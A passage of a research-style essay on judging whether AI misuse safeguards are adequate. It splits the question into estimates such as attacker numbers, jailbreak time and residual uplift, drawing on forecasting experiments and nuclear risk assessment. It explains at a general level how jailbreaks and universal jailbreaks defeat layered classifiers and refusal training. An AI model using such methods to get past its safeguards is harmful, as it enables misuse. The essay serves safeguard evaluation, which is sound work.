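# Decomposing AI safeguard adequacy into quantities experts can estimate

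## What a safeguard review decides and why "safe enough" is hard to estimate

AI companies equip their most capable models with safeguards, measures that stop people from using a model to cause harm or make it harder to do so. Before a company releases a model that could help people make a biological weapon or attack a power grid, someone has to judge whether its safeguards are good enough. That judgment helps the company decide whether to release the model to everyone, release it to a restricted group, or hold it back until the safeguards improve.

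A reviewer can make that judgment in one step, by weighing everything together. Decomposition instead replaces the one hard estimate with several component estimates, such as how many people would try to cause the harm and how long the safeguards would delay them, which reviewers then combine using a stated rule. Engineers similarly estimate the risk of a reactor accident from the failure rates of pumps and valves.

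### Safeguards, jailbreaks and red teams

The most familiar safeguard is refusal training, which teaches the model to decline certain requests. Other safeguards sit outside the model. Classifiers are separate AI systems that read a user's request and the model's reply and block what looks dangerous. Identity checks and account bans make it harder to keep trying. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that uses all of these, pays a bounty to anyone who reports a hole, and updates the model and its classifiers every 24 hours to close known holes. Anthropic (2026), the maker of the Claude models, describes on its policy page a plan from October 2024 with four layers: access controls, real-time classifiers, slower monitoring that examines conversations more closely, and a procedure for finding and patching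 whatever got through.

Attackers usually get past safeguards with a jailbreak, a way of phrasing a request so that the model gives help it would otherwise refuse. Some jailbreaks work on one question and fail on the next. A universal jailbreak is a reusable method that restores nearly all the help the model would give without safeguards, so an attacker has to find or buy only one. The effect of the safeguards is the difference in help between the unguarded model (without safeguards) and the guarded model (with them), and a universal jailbreak removes most of that difference.

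To measure that difference, developers use red teams, people paid to try to get past the safeguards. Anthropic has run a public bounty with hundreds of participants, and it aimed to build an internal method that finds at least as much as all of them together. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met that goal in October 2026 with an automated system, which it compared with the bounties run against its biological-weapons classifiers between April and September.

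A red team might find that a skilled person needed forty hours to get useful answers from a model, but that number alone doesn't establish whether the model is safe. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe Google DeepMind's approach in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They call it naive to argue that outsiders cannot cause real harm with a model if the company's own testers cannot cause simulated harm, because a real attacker may put in far more effort than the testers did. To compensate, they give the red team advantages such as full knowledge of the safeguards. Even then, they write, red teaming can show how difficult it is to reach a dangerous capability, "but more research is needed to relate that to overall risk."

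Clymer and colleagues also find it hard to connect the results of large red-teaming exercises to real decisions. They grant that extreme results are easy to interpret. For example, safeguards have done their job if getting past them takes longer than the model's help would save. Results in between are harder to interpret. Forty hours of work is a serious obstacle to a bored teenager but a minor one to someone who has already spent a year on a plot, and reviewers can't tell from the figure how many of each there are.

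### Three questions inside one

"Is this safe enough?" combines the questions of what will happen, how much risk is acceptable, and how sure one must be.

Predicting what will happen is a job for experts, such as biologists, security researchers and people who study terrorism. They have to compare the risk if the company releases the model with the risk if it doesn't. The baseline is the risk without the release, given the other tools attackers would still have. Uplift is how much the model's availability increases an attacker's success, or total risk, over that baseline. A model can give alarming answers and still add little uplift if a search engine and a rival's model would have helped the attacker nearly as much.

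Whoever is responsible for the release decision, such as a chief executive, a board or a regulator, has to set a risk threshold, the level of risk above which the company will not release the model. This means weighing possible deaths against the good the model would do, and a virologist is no better qualified to make that judgment than anyone else. Clymer and colleagues write the threshold as T, an amount of expected harm that could be measured in deaths per year or in money. They note that a developer whose policy uses only terms like "high" or "medium" risk must turn them into numbers before anyone can show that a model's risk falls below the threshold.

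Confidence also matters, because a reasonable person may think that an estimate well below the threshold could be wrong by a factor of ten. Experts can report how uncertain they are, but they can't say how much uncertainty a company should tolerate.

In an invented case, two reviewers, Ana and Ben, must answer all three questions with one word, "adequate" or "inadequate". They accept the same forecast. Without the model they expect one successful attack of a certain kind per century, and with the guarded model on the market they expect 1.3. Each attack would kill about a thousand people, so the release adds three expected deaths a year. They also agree that the forecast is uncertain, with a one in twenty chance that the true figure is above thirty. Ana would accept up to ten added deaths a year because of what the model could do for medicine, so she answers "adequate". Ben would accept only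 one, so he answers "inadequate". More red teaming could not settle this, because they don't disagree about any fact. A colleague who shared Ana's limit of ten could still answer "inadequate" if they required 99 per cent confidence that the toll was below it.

Agreement can be just as misleading. In another review, Ana and Ben both answer "adequate". Ana believes that a determined amateur could jailbreak the model in an afternoon but would learn little that is not already easy to find. Ben believes that the model without safeguards would help an amateur enormously, but that hardly any amateur could get past the safeguards within a year. If Ana is right about the safeguards and Ben is right about the model, the release is dangerous even though both approved it. If someone published a universal jailbreak, only Ben would have to reverse the verdict.

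Both cases are reasons to collect the estimates separately from the verdict. Splitting the estimates further does not always make them more accurate, so whether it helps is an empirical question.

### How current frameworks word the test

The large developers publish frameworks that commit them to some test of whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before the company deploys a model whose capabilities cross a set level. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but it attaches no probability to "sufficiently". Soon after publication, a critic wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the directions for misuse safeguards were fine, but that it was "very unclear what level of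 assurance would suffice."

In September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to reach the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The 2025 framework listed no safeguards for that level and required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified them. The company therefore had to work out which safeguards would suffice when the model was already in development. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed an approach that went beyond the current framework.

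Anthropic has moved further from a fixed test. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version of the company's policy defined the measures that would keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level and committed the company to pause if it could not put them in place. The version in force since July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic reasons that if a careful developer stops alone, the least careful developers may set the pace. For models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons, the policy recommends that a developer make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but does not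 guarantee it. It firmly plans to keep protections at least as robust as those it already has.

Such a plan is easier to audit than a strong argument, since an auditor can compare two classifiers in a test. But it gives weaker assurance, because adequacy depends on the model and the attackers as well as on the safeguards. Safeguards that delay an attacker by forty hours may be ample for one model and far too little for its successor, because the same forty hours of effort now gives the attacker access to a more capable model.

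Google DeepMind's approach, as Shah and colleagues describe it, is that safeguards must reduce risk to "adequate levels", and that the developer should write a detailed argument that they do, then have a red team attack its assumptions. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to separating the three questions. Under its safety chapter, published in 2025, signatories set criteria for acceptable risk, apply them to each risk with a safety margin for uncertainty, and go ahead only if the result is acceptable. But the developer chooses the criteria. OpenAI (2026) addresses the Code and a similar California law in a separate governance document, and keeps the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

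The frameworks also differ in what they compare a model with. OpenAI's "High" level for biological and chemical risk depends on how much a model helps a novice relative to the tools of 2021. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses, as an example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Both thresholds determine when a model is dangerous enough to need strong safeguards, and a fixed date is useful for that because the standard does not loosen each time a competitor releases something. But the same model could show large uplift over the tools of 2021 and almost none over those available last month, so a reviewer who wants to know what this release would change needs the baseline defined above, which includes the tools attackers have today.

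OpenAI and Anthropic have similar procedures for deciding on safeguards. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends the level and type of safeguards, and the leadership approves or rejects the recommendation. At Anthropic, subject experts draft the risk assessment, and the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether it is adequate and whether to approve any release. Anthropic also commits to explaining whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. This division of labour is right in outline, but it works only if the experts give the decision-makers estimates, because a recommendation that the safeguards are sufficient already includes somebody's view of how much risk is acceptable.

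### A verdict from November 2026, and the next people to ask

Anthropic recently had to make such a judgment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The same essay describes a separate delay of at least six weeks in training the next model (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

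The verdict was costly, which is some reason to take it seriously. It applied a standard that rises with capability, but Amodei's statement gives no figure for the classifiers or for the standard. An outsider cannot tell whether the company concluded that jailbreaks were becoming easier, that the new models would give attackers more help, or that it should tolerate less risk than before. Each would call for a different remedy, and only the first is clearly a fault in the classifiers.

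More outsiders may soon be able to ask whether an AI company's safeguards are adequate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes testing and auditing as a principle for legislation. He notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed in September 2026, favours evaluators working inside the companies. Johnson reports that Anthropic has already brought in outside evaluators, including METR, SecureBio and Accenture, and given them "employee-like access" to its models. The legislation Amodei proposes would go beyond such voluntary access. Ortutay quotes the essay's call for "rigorous, mandatory testing" by government agencies, outside organizations they license, or both.

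An auditor can check fairly easily whether a company followed its own procedure. Anthropic already commissions a roughly annual review of that kind, and its policy limits the review to procedure and excludes substantive outcomes. Checking whether the risk assessment is right is harder, and Anthropic concedes that no well-established organizations or procedures exist for public outside review of its risk reports. An auditor who has only "sufficiently minimize" or "a strong argument" to work from can do little more than agree or disagree. To find out where a company's reasoning fails, the auditor needs the estimates behind the verdict, and there are four to ask for:

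- How many attackers make a sustained attempt at the harm in a given period, and what share of them succeed.
- How much working time an attacker spends getting past the safeguards to obtain a given amount of help.
- How much the guarded model still raises an attacker's chance of success over the baseline.
- How many deaths, or how much financial loss, a successful attempt causes.

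## Deciding whether to split the question

A reviewer could skip those four estimates and ask an expert directly how many deaths a release would add each year. This holistic estimate is quicker, and each component question adds another chance of error. Since the 1970s, researchers have tested which approach is more accurate, mostly on quantities they could look up in an almanac.

### Experiments with almanac questions

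In *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975) asked 151 business students to estimate up to five quantities, such as the number of American families and the pounds of tobacco the country produced in 1969. A random half estimated the quantities directly. The others estimated components of each quantity, and the researchers combined their answers. For the number of high-school dropouts, the components were the US population, the share of people in school, the share of students who were in high school, and the share of high-school students who dropped out that year. The researchers scored each answer by its error ratio, which is the larger of the estimate and the true value divided by the smaller. A perfect answer scores 1, and an answer that is half or double the true value scores 2.

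They tested the students in three groups, which gave 13 comparisons between split and direct estimates. Splitting did worse in one and significantly better in nine, and it helped most on the hardest questions. Students estimated the number of families well either way. On the tobacco question, 64 per cent of the direct estimates were off by a factor of ten or more, against 20 per cent of the split ones. The hardest question was how many postcards people had sent to a radio contest. In one group, splitting cut the median error ratio on that question from 831 to 148, which was a large improvement but still too inaccurate to be useful.

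MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, suspected that splitting helps only when a quantity is both extreme and unfamiliar. They reanalysed 15 problems from the 1975 study and a similar 1988 study. Splitting helped on all nine problems where the true value was above ten million and people were very unsure of it. On six of those nine, the typical error ratio fell from 99.3 to 3.0. Splitting had no overall effect on the remaining six of the 15 problems, and it made estimates slightly worse on five of them, with the error ratio rising from 1.8 to 2.3.

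They then ran an experiment with 280 people recruited through advertisements in a university newspaper, again assigning them at random to direct or component questions. The average error ratios were as follows.

| Quantity (US unless stated) | Asked directly | Split |
|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin | 1.82 | 1.41 |
| Number of presidents | 1.23 | 1.35 |
| Argentine immigrants per year | 4.89 | 46.77 |
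| Bank failures in a year | 10.45 | 19.50 |
| Area in square miles | 33.88 | 1.70 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 7.76 | 10.96 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 19.95 | 15.85 |
| Car accidents per year | 93.33 | 1.86 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 17.38 | 10.00 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide per year | 45.71 | 6.92 |

The last six quantities run to millions or billions. Splitting the question improved the estimates for five of them, though the gain was statistically significant for only three. It worsened the estimates for three of the four small quantities. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the typical gain on the large quantities as roughly twentyfold, but they calculated it by subtracting one error ratio from the other. Dividing the ratios gives a median gain of about 3.4-fold. By the same measure, splitting made the estimates for the small quantities about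 1.4 times worse.

Splitting the question about Argentine immigrants went badly because its components were no easier to estimate than the whole. Participants disagreed about each part as much as about the total. One component was the US population, and the median guess was off by a factor of nearly two. In practice a reviewer would look that figure up, but there is no such source for the number of people planning an attack.

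### Probabilities and calibration

A safeguard review needs probabilities as well as quantities, and a single event is not enough to tell whether a probability was right. Researchers therefore check whether people are well calibrated, meaning that about 60 per cent of the statements they give a 60 per cent chance turn out to be true.

MacGregor and Armstrong asked participants how likely each estimate was to fall within 10 per cent of the truth. People who answered directly expected 38.9 per cent of their answers to be that close, but only 10.9 per cent were. For people who answered component questions, the figures were 32.6 and 9.0 per cent. Splitting the question therefore cut overconfidence from 28.0 to 23.6 percentage points, but only because people were less confident in their answers.

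Two other teams published conflicting results in 1993. Hora, Dodd and Hora asked people for full probability distributions and found that those built from components were better calibrated. Henrion, Fischer and Mullin, in *Divide and Conquer?*, found no improvement in accuracy or calibration, although their conditions should have favoured splitting. As MacGregor and Armstrong recount, Henrion's team told participants the US population, and the participants reported that the components were easier to estimate than the whole. A reviewer therefore cannot assume that the combined answer will be better just because an expert finds the parts easier to estimate.

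*Conditioned Assessment of Subjective Probabilities* (Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher, 1996) tests splitting probabilities rather than quantities. In two experiments, graduate business students judged 32 general-knowledge questions. For the split version, they considered a related event, then judged the probability of the answer if that event was true and if it was false, and the researchers combined these judgments mathematically. The split judgments were more accurate, as measured by the squared gap between probability and outcome, and more consistent when students repeated the questionnaire. The researchers credit the arithmetic, which reduced random error and pulled back probabilities that were too close to 0 or 1.

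### How random errors combine

Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer had already worked out when this kind of arithmetic should help in *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* (1988). They borrowed a model from psychological testing, in which each answer equals the person's settled opinion plus a random error that would differ on another day.

Suppose an expert has to judge the chance that an attempt succeeds. The expert splits it by whether the attacker has laboratory training, and judges three numbers: the chance *q* that the attacker is trained, the chance *a* that a trained attacker succeeds, and the chance *b* that an untrained one does. The combined estimate is

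*qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*.

An error in *a* moves this total by only *q* times its size, and an error in *b* by only 1 − *q* times. An error in *q* shifts weight between the two outcomes, so it moves the total by *a* − *b* times its size. If the errors are independent, their squares add. Writing σ for the typical size of each error, the squared error of the total is approximately

*q*²σ*ₐ*² + (1 − *q*)²σ*_b*² + (*a* − *b*)²σ*_q*².

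Suppose every answer, including a direct one, is typically off by 10 percentage points:

- With *q* at 50 per cent, *a* at 60 and *b* at 20, the combined estimate is typically off by about 8 points. Splitting helps because the total averages two separate errors.
- With *q* at 90 per cent instead, the error is about 10 points, no better than asking directly, because nearly all the weight falls on one answer.
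- With *q* at 50 per cent, *a* at 95 and *b* at 5, the error exceeds 11 points. Training now almost decides the outcome, so any mistake about how many attackers have it passes into the total nearly in full.

A reviewer should still split on something relevant, because a good split makes the remaining questions easier. The example leaves this out by assuming that the expert judges every number equally well. *An analysis of decomposition for subjective estimation in decision analysis* (Andradòttir and Bier, 1998) lets the choice of event affect how precise the later answers are. Its results agree with the usual advice in decision analysis when people can judge the chance of the event reasonably well, and it compares choosing the event to dividing a population into groups for a survey.

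Adding more parts does not always help either. *Choosing the number of conditioning events in judgemental forecasting* (1997) criticises earlier models for assuming that people judge each part equally well however many there are. Without that assumption, splitting always helps in some cases, never helps in others, and sometimes helps only near a best number of parts. In an experiment reported in *Effects of Decomposition Level on the Intrarater Reliability of Multiattribute Alternative Evaluation* (Cho, 1992), people rated six imaginary jobs twice, two weeks apart, using anything from one overall score to twelve separate attributes. Using more attributes made the scores more repeatable, with diminishing returns, but did not clearly make people rank the jobs more consistently.

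All these cases involve weighted averages. Risk estimates usually involve products, which have no weights to shrink the errors. In an invented case, the true figures are 20 attempts a year, a 1 per cent chance of success and 500 deaths per success, so the true toll is 20 × 0.01 × 500 = 100 deaths a year. An expert's estimate of each figure is typically too high or too low by a factor of two.

On a logarithmic scale multiplication becomes addition, and a factor of two is an error of 0.30. What happens to the total depends on whether the three errors are related:

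- If they are independent, the typical error is √3 × 0.30 = 0.52, a factor of 3.3. An expert who doubles two of the figures and halves the other gets 200 deaths.
- If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the typical error is √6 × 0.30 = 0.74, a factor of about 5.5.
- If they always move together, the error is 3 × 0.30 = 0.90, a factor of eight. An expert who doubles all three figures gets 800 deaths.

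The product is therefore less accurate than any of its components, and splitting the question helps only if a direct estimate would have been even less accurate. In MacGregor and Armstrong's reanalysis, direct estimates of six hard quantities were typically off by a factor of 99, so an eightfold error would have been a great improvement. Direct estimates of the five easy quantities were off by a factor of 1.8, a smaller error than the product's in this example. MacGregor warns in a later review, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, that products are especially sensitive to correlated errors.

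The model by Ravinder and colleagues covers only random error. It measures each answer against the person's own settled opinion, so a consistent bias counts as no error. An expert who overrates every attacker's competence will give the same inflated answers next month and look reliable. If the whole panel shares that belief, surveying more panelists won't reveal the bias.

### Why the experiments disagree

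The size and familiarity of the quantity explain much of the conflict, but the choice of components matters too. In the 1975 study, two of the researchers and another professor wrote the components, deliberately choosing ones that people would know something about. In a small side test, 11 students who devised their own components for two problems did worse on both than 11 students given ready-made ones, though the difference could have been chance.

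Ready-made components also have a drawback. Splitting a question can reduce accuracy when the components are less familiar than the whole or so numerous that people tire, according to a 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues quoted in the forum post *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak*. The review also found surprisingly few studies that compared split forecasts with a control group.

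A commenter on the post raised the further problem that people who answer component questions also think for longer, which could explain the gain. The 1975 figures give this some support. In the group with the simplest instructions, the median error ratio on tobacco was 103.2 for direct answers and 2.1 for split ones. The researchers told another group to use the full 15 minutes, and its ratios were 9.0 and 5.7. That group also had reworded questions in a different order, so time may not fully explain the difference. Still, a fair comparison would give both methods the same time, and a reviewer who wants a good direct estimate should not settle for an expert's first thought.

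### From almanacs to attacks

Splitting helped most with quantities that are extreme and unfamiliar, and the expected toll from a model's release is both. But the extreme values that MacGregor and Armstrong tested were all large. They mention an extremely small one, the yearly chance of dying of botulism (about one in a hundred million), only as an example. The forum post points out that the studies in the 2006 review mostly dealt with trends over time, which are quite unlike multiplied probabilities for a single event. Kleinmuntz and colleagues did test probabilities, but part of the gain they found came from making extreme judgments less extreme. That could make the estimate worse for an event whose true chance is one in ten thousand.

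Unlike tobacco harvests, attackers also adapt. If a company tightens its account bans, some attackers give up, some work harder and some switch to a rival's model. The number of attempts and the chance of success then change together, and an expert who misjudges how determined attackers are will get both wrong in the same direction. It is therefore safer to assume that the typical error is closer to a factor of eight than to a factor of 3.3.

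Splitting the question lets reviewers give the biology to biologists and the question of motive to people who study terrorism. It also lets them replace some guesses with measurements, such as the hours a red team needed. These experiments barely tested those advantages, because the participants answered every component from memory. MacGregor and Armstrong expected the use of different experts and known values to affect how useful splitting is, but they tested only individuals with no other data.

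A safety team could test whether splitting helps with the kind of question it needs to answer. The forum post proposes that four forecasters spend 20 minutes on each of 70 yes-or-no questions, splitting a random selection of them, and estimates that this would take less than six hours. The questions would have to resolve soon, so they could be about smaller security incidents but not catastrophes.

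### Language models as forecasters

Recent work on decomposition often uses language models in place of students. *How Much Coffee Was Consumed During EMNLP 2019?* (2021) trained T5, an early language model, on rough estimation problems. In one case the model split the problem correctly but estimated the parts so badly that its answer was off by a factor of more than a thousand. In another, it split the problem in a meaningless way but got nearly the right answer. Models have improved greatly since then, but a human panel can make either mistake, so a reviewer should check the split and the estimates separately.

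*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) includes a procedure that a human panel could copy. One AI forecaster writes one to five sub-questions, and others answer them without knowing the main question. The first forecaster then considers their forecasts and answers the main question. Experts who don't know the main question cannot bias their answers towards the verdict they want, though they may miss context that matters. The final answer is a new judgment rather than a calculation from the sub-question forecasts, so a review that adopted this step would lose the stated rule that lets an auditor retrace the result.

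In *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), forecasters predicted from training data whether a model would become misaligned. One that split the problem scored 0.801, where guessing scores 0.5, and beat all 17 leading models that the researchers asked directly. But it was also the only one trained on the benchmark, so the result can't show how much of its lead came from splitting.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) gives evidence about the bias that the error model leaves out. The researchers assigned language models different ways of splitting the same estimation problem, such as scaling down from a national total, multiplying up from a single unit, or taking the midpoint of a lower and an upper bound. They found that errors the models share on a question limit how much combining their answers can help. Human experts who have read the same few case histories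 may face the same limit.

### A rule for choosing

MacGregor and Armstrong's procedure is to measure how unsure people are, check whether the quantity is extreme, and compare how much people disagree about the parts with how much they disagree about the whole. The version below adapts it for a safeguard review and uses the arithmetic above to allow for correlated errors.

1. If someone can count or measure the quantity itself, use the measurement and do not split.
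2. Otherwise, ask each expert for a holistic estimate, in private and before showing any components. Set aside the highest and lowest quarters of the answers, and divide the highest remaining answer by the lowest to get the spread.
3. If the spread is below ten and the quantity is of a familiar size, keep the holistic estimate.
4. If not, draft the components, ask about each one, and find its spread in the same way. Multiply the spreads together to get the worst case, in which all the errors move together. For the best case, in which they are independent, take the logarithm of each spread, square it, add the squares, take the square root and convert back.
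5. Split if even the worst case is smaller than the holistic spread. Ask directly, or look for better components, if even the best case is larger. If the holistic spread lies between the two, do both.

Suppose experts' holistic estimates vary by a factor of 100, and their estimates of three components that multiply together vary by factors of 4, 10 and 3. The combined estimate would vary by a factor of 120 if the component errors were perfectly correlated, and by about 18 if they were independent. Splitting the question could therefore make the estimate more or less precise, so the reviewer should ask for both holistic and component estimates.

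The total harm from a release is an exception and always needs both a direct and a split estimate, because experts can agree closely and still be wrong. In the 1994 experiment, half of the direct estimates of yearly car accidents lay between 100,000 and about 1.5 million, but the true figure was 24.1 million. The split estimates varied more but were much closer to it, so a reviewer who looked only at agreement would have chosen the less accurate method.

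If the two estimates of total harm differ by more than a factor of ten, the reviewer should find out why before anyone combines them. The cause may be one bad component or a route to harm that the split left out. People tend to skip this step. In a 1991 study that MacGregor and Armstrong describe, participants with two conflicting estimates of the same quantity usually settled on a figure in between.

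## Building the chain from attempted attack to harm

A reviewer who splits the question has to choose the components and a rule for combining the answers. Probabilistic risk assessment supplies both. The US Department of Defense and NASA developed its main techniques in the decade before 1975, nuclear engineers took them up, and researchers have recently adapted them to AI.

### Three questions

*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) reduces a risk analysis to three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? The analyst answers them with a list in which each line gives a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its damage *x*. The paper defines risk as the complete list of these triplets.

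Kaplan and Garrick consider the common definition of risk as probability times consequence misleading, because it makes very different scenarios look the same. An attack that kills one person every year and an attack that kills a thousand people once in a thousand years both come to one expected death a year. To keep the difference visible, the analyst can sort the scenarios by damage and add up their probabilities, starting from the worst, which gives the chance of at least a certain amount of damage. A well-known example is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which put the chance that an accident at a given plant kills at least 10 people at 1 in 3 million a year. For at least 100 deaths it was 1 in 10 million, and for at least 1,000 it was 1 in 100 million.

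The average harm is enough for a company whose threshold is a number of expected deaths per year, but a board that fears one catastrophe more than many small attacks needs the full distribution of harm. The reviewer should therefore keep the scenarios separate for as long as possible.

Nobody can list every scenario, so Kaplan and Garrick add a last line, "other", for everything the analysts have not thought of, and give it a probability like every line above it. Analysts can always use the fact that none of these unlisted scenarios has happened yet as evidence about that probability.

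They also distinguish a risk from a hazard, which is only a source of danger. The ocean is a hazard, and the risk of crossing it is large in a rowboat and small in the liner *Queen Elizabeth*. They express this as risk = hazard ÷ safeguards, so better safeguards can make a risk as small as one likes but never zero. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) applies the same distinction to AI. A high score on a test of dangerous capabilities shows that a hazard exists, so it can inform a risk estimate but not replace one.

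### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree starts with a trigger, such as a burst cooling pipe in a reactor, and traces what could happen next. The tree branches on whether the emergency cooling starts, then on whether the containment building holds. Each path ends in a different outcome, ranging from repair costs to a release of radioactive material.

A fault tree starts from an unwanted event, such as the failure of a reactor's emergency cooling, and works backwards to its causes. If either of two pumps could cool the reactor, both have to fail for cooling to fail, so the analyst joins their failures with "and". If one stuck valve would block both pumps, the analyst adds it with "or". Engineers have records of how often pumps and valves fail, so they can estimate how often the whole system would fail even if it never has.

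In a safeguard review, the trigger is the start of an attempt and the unwanted event is the harm. An event tree is convenient for following an attacker past each safeguard in turn, and a fault tree is convenient for working out what the attacker has to accomplish. Both use the same logic, and analysts usually combine them.

### Lessons from nuclear power

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400) was the first full test of these methods on reactors. Sixty people worked on it over three years under Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They used event trees to define thousands of accident paths and fault trees to estimate how often each safety system would fail. They put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, with an uncertainty of a factor of five either way (1 in 100,000 to 1 in 4,000). The study left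 it to "a broader segment of society" to judge whether that risk was acceptable.

The report had a hostile reception. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* lists unsound risk comparisons, incomplete data, flawed calculations and too little peer review among its faults. The NRC asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to examine it. In Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, the group judged event trees and fault trees sound and recommended that the NRC use them more widely, but was much harsher about how Rasmussen's team had arrived at its numbers.

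Rasmussen's team estimated how often three neighbouring control rods, which shut a reactor down, would all fail. A single rod fails about once in 10,000 times. If rods fail independently, all three fail once in a trillion times. If one failure in a hundred has a cause that disables all three, they all fail once in a million times. The team could not tell which model was right, so they took the geometric mean of the two results, once in a billion. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". An ordinary average would have been hundreds of times higher, and nobody had a reason to prefer one average to the other.

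Developers can easily make the same mistake with AI safeguards. Suppose a developer has three layers that each stop 99 per cent of attempts. If they fail independently, one attempt in a million gets through. But if one in ten of the attempts that beat the first layer uses a universal jailbreak that also beats the other two, at least one in a thousand gets through. Testing each layer separately gives the same results in both cases, so the developer has to test the layers together.

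Lewis and colleagues could not say whether 1 in 20,000 was too high or too low, but they were certain that Rasmussen's team had understated the uncertainty. They called the team's factor of five "too small" but did not offer a replacement. They blamed thin data, the difficulty of putting numbers on shared causes of failure, and errors that the team had not carried through to the final result. In *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, the consultancy Science Applications, Inc. mostly defended the study's caution, concluding that the average was most likely too high by a factor of 12, but it also found the error range too narrow by a factor of 13. Where data are scarce, Lewis and colleagues preferred an upper and a lower bound to a single number.

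They trusted the study more as a guide to which accidents mattered most. It had identified small coolant leaks and human error as important contributors to the risk, and they complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not reflect this. Early in 1979 the commission partly rejected the study. The accident at Three Mile Island happened two months later and involved a small loss of coolant and operator error. According to the NRC's historian in Wellock (2011), *The Reactor Safety Study*, the accident revived interest in the method, and by 1982 the commission's chairman was calling it important for licensing and setting research priorities. A safeguard review may likewise be more reliable for identifying which step limits attackers than for estimating how many people would die.

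The NRC assessed the risks of five plants in *Severe Accident Risks* (1990), known as NUREG-1150. Its analysts estimated how often accidents start, how they develop, how radioactive material spreads, and what harm it does outside the plant. *Use of expert judgment in NUREG-1150* describes two changes from the earlier study. The analysts used a formal procedure to collect expert judgments on the most important issues, and they carried out a comprehensive uncertainty analysis, which Rasmussen's team had not done.

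### Four factors

The research organisation SaferAI has adapted this approach to the misuse of AI. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, estimate the yearly harm from one scenario as a product of four factors:

*yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success*

The chain separates the number of attackers from the number of attempts because AI can affect them differently. A capable model may lead more people to attempt attacks, and it may also let existing attackers work faster. Estimating both numbers adds little complexity.

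In a companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) apply the equation to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. They call their numbers illustrative and advise against basing decisions on them. They find that AI raises the risk through all four factors and that no single factor dominates across the scenarios. A reviewer who asks only whether a model makes attacks more likely to succeed may therefore miss much of the model's effect on risk.

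Circumvention time and remaining uplift do not appear in the equation. They help a reviewer work out how far the safeguards lower each factor.

### Combining the steps of an attempt

The chance of success usually needs the most splitting, because an attempt has many steps. Murray and colleagues combine the steps with three rules:

- AND applies when the attacker needs every step. The reviewer multiplies the probabilities.
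- OR applies when any one of several routes is enough and the attacker can try them all. The reviewer multiplies the chances that each route fails and subtracts the result from one.
- CHOICE applies when any one route is enough but taking it rules out the others. The reviewer can average the routes' chances of success, weighted by how often attackers choose each.

In an invented example, criminals use an unguarded model to steal data from companies. They can get in by deceiving an employee or exploiting a software flaw. They then have to find the data and get it out, either over the network or with an insider's help. Trying one way of getting it out would expose them before they could try the other.

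| Step | Rule | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get in | OR: deception 30%, software flaw 20% | 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 | 44% |
| Find the data, once in | Single estimate | | 50% |
| Get the data out, once found | CHOICE: network 60%, insider 40%; 70% of attackers choose the network | 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 | 54% |
| Whole attempt | AND | 0.44 × 0.50 × 0.54 | 12% |

If the reviewer wrongly treated the last step as an OR, its estimated chance of success would rise to 76 per cent, and that of the whole attempt to 17 per cent. The OR rule assumes that the routes fail independently. If companies that resist deception are usually the ones that fix their software, the true chance of getting in is closer to 30 per cent than to 44.

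Each rule treats a step as either a success or a failure. Lewis and colleagues noted the same limitation in reactor studies, where valves sometimes leak rather than fail completely. A guarded model can similarly give an answer that is only partly useful, so the reviewer has to decide how much help counts as success.

### What each estimate must assume

Multiplying the steps gives the right answer only if each estimate assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. For *n* steps, the chain rule of probability is

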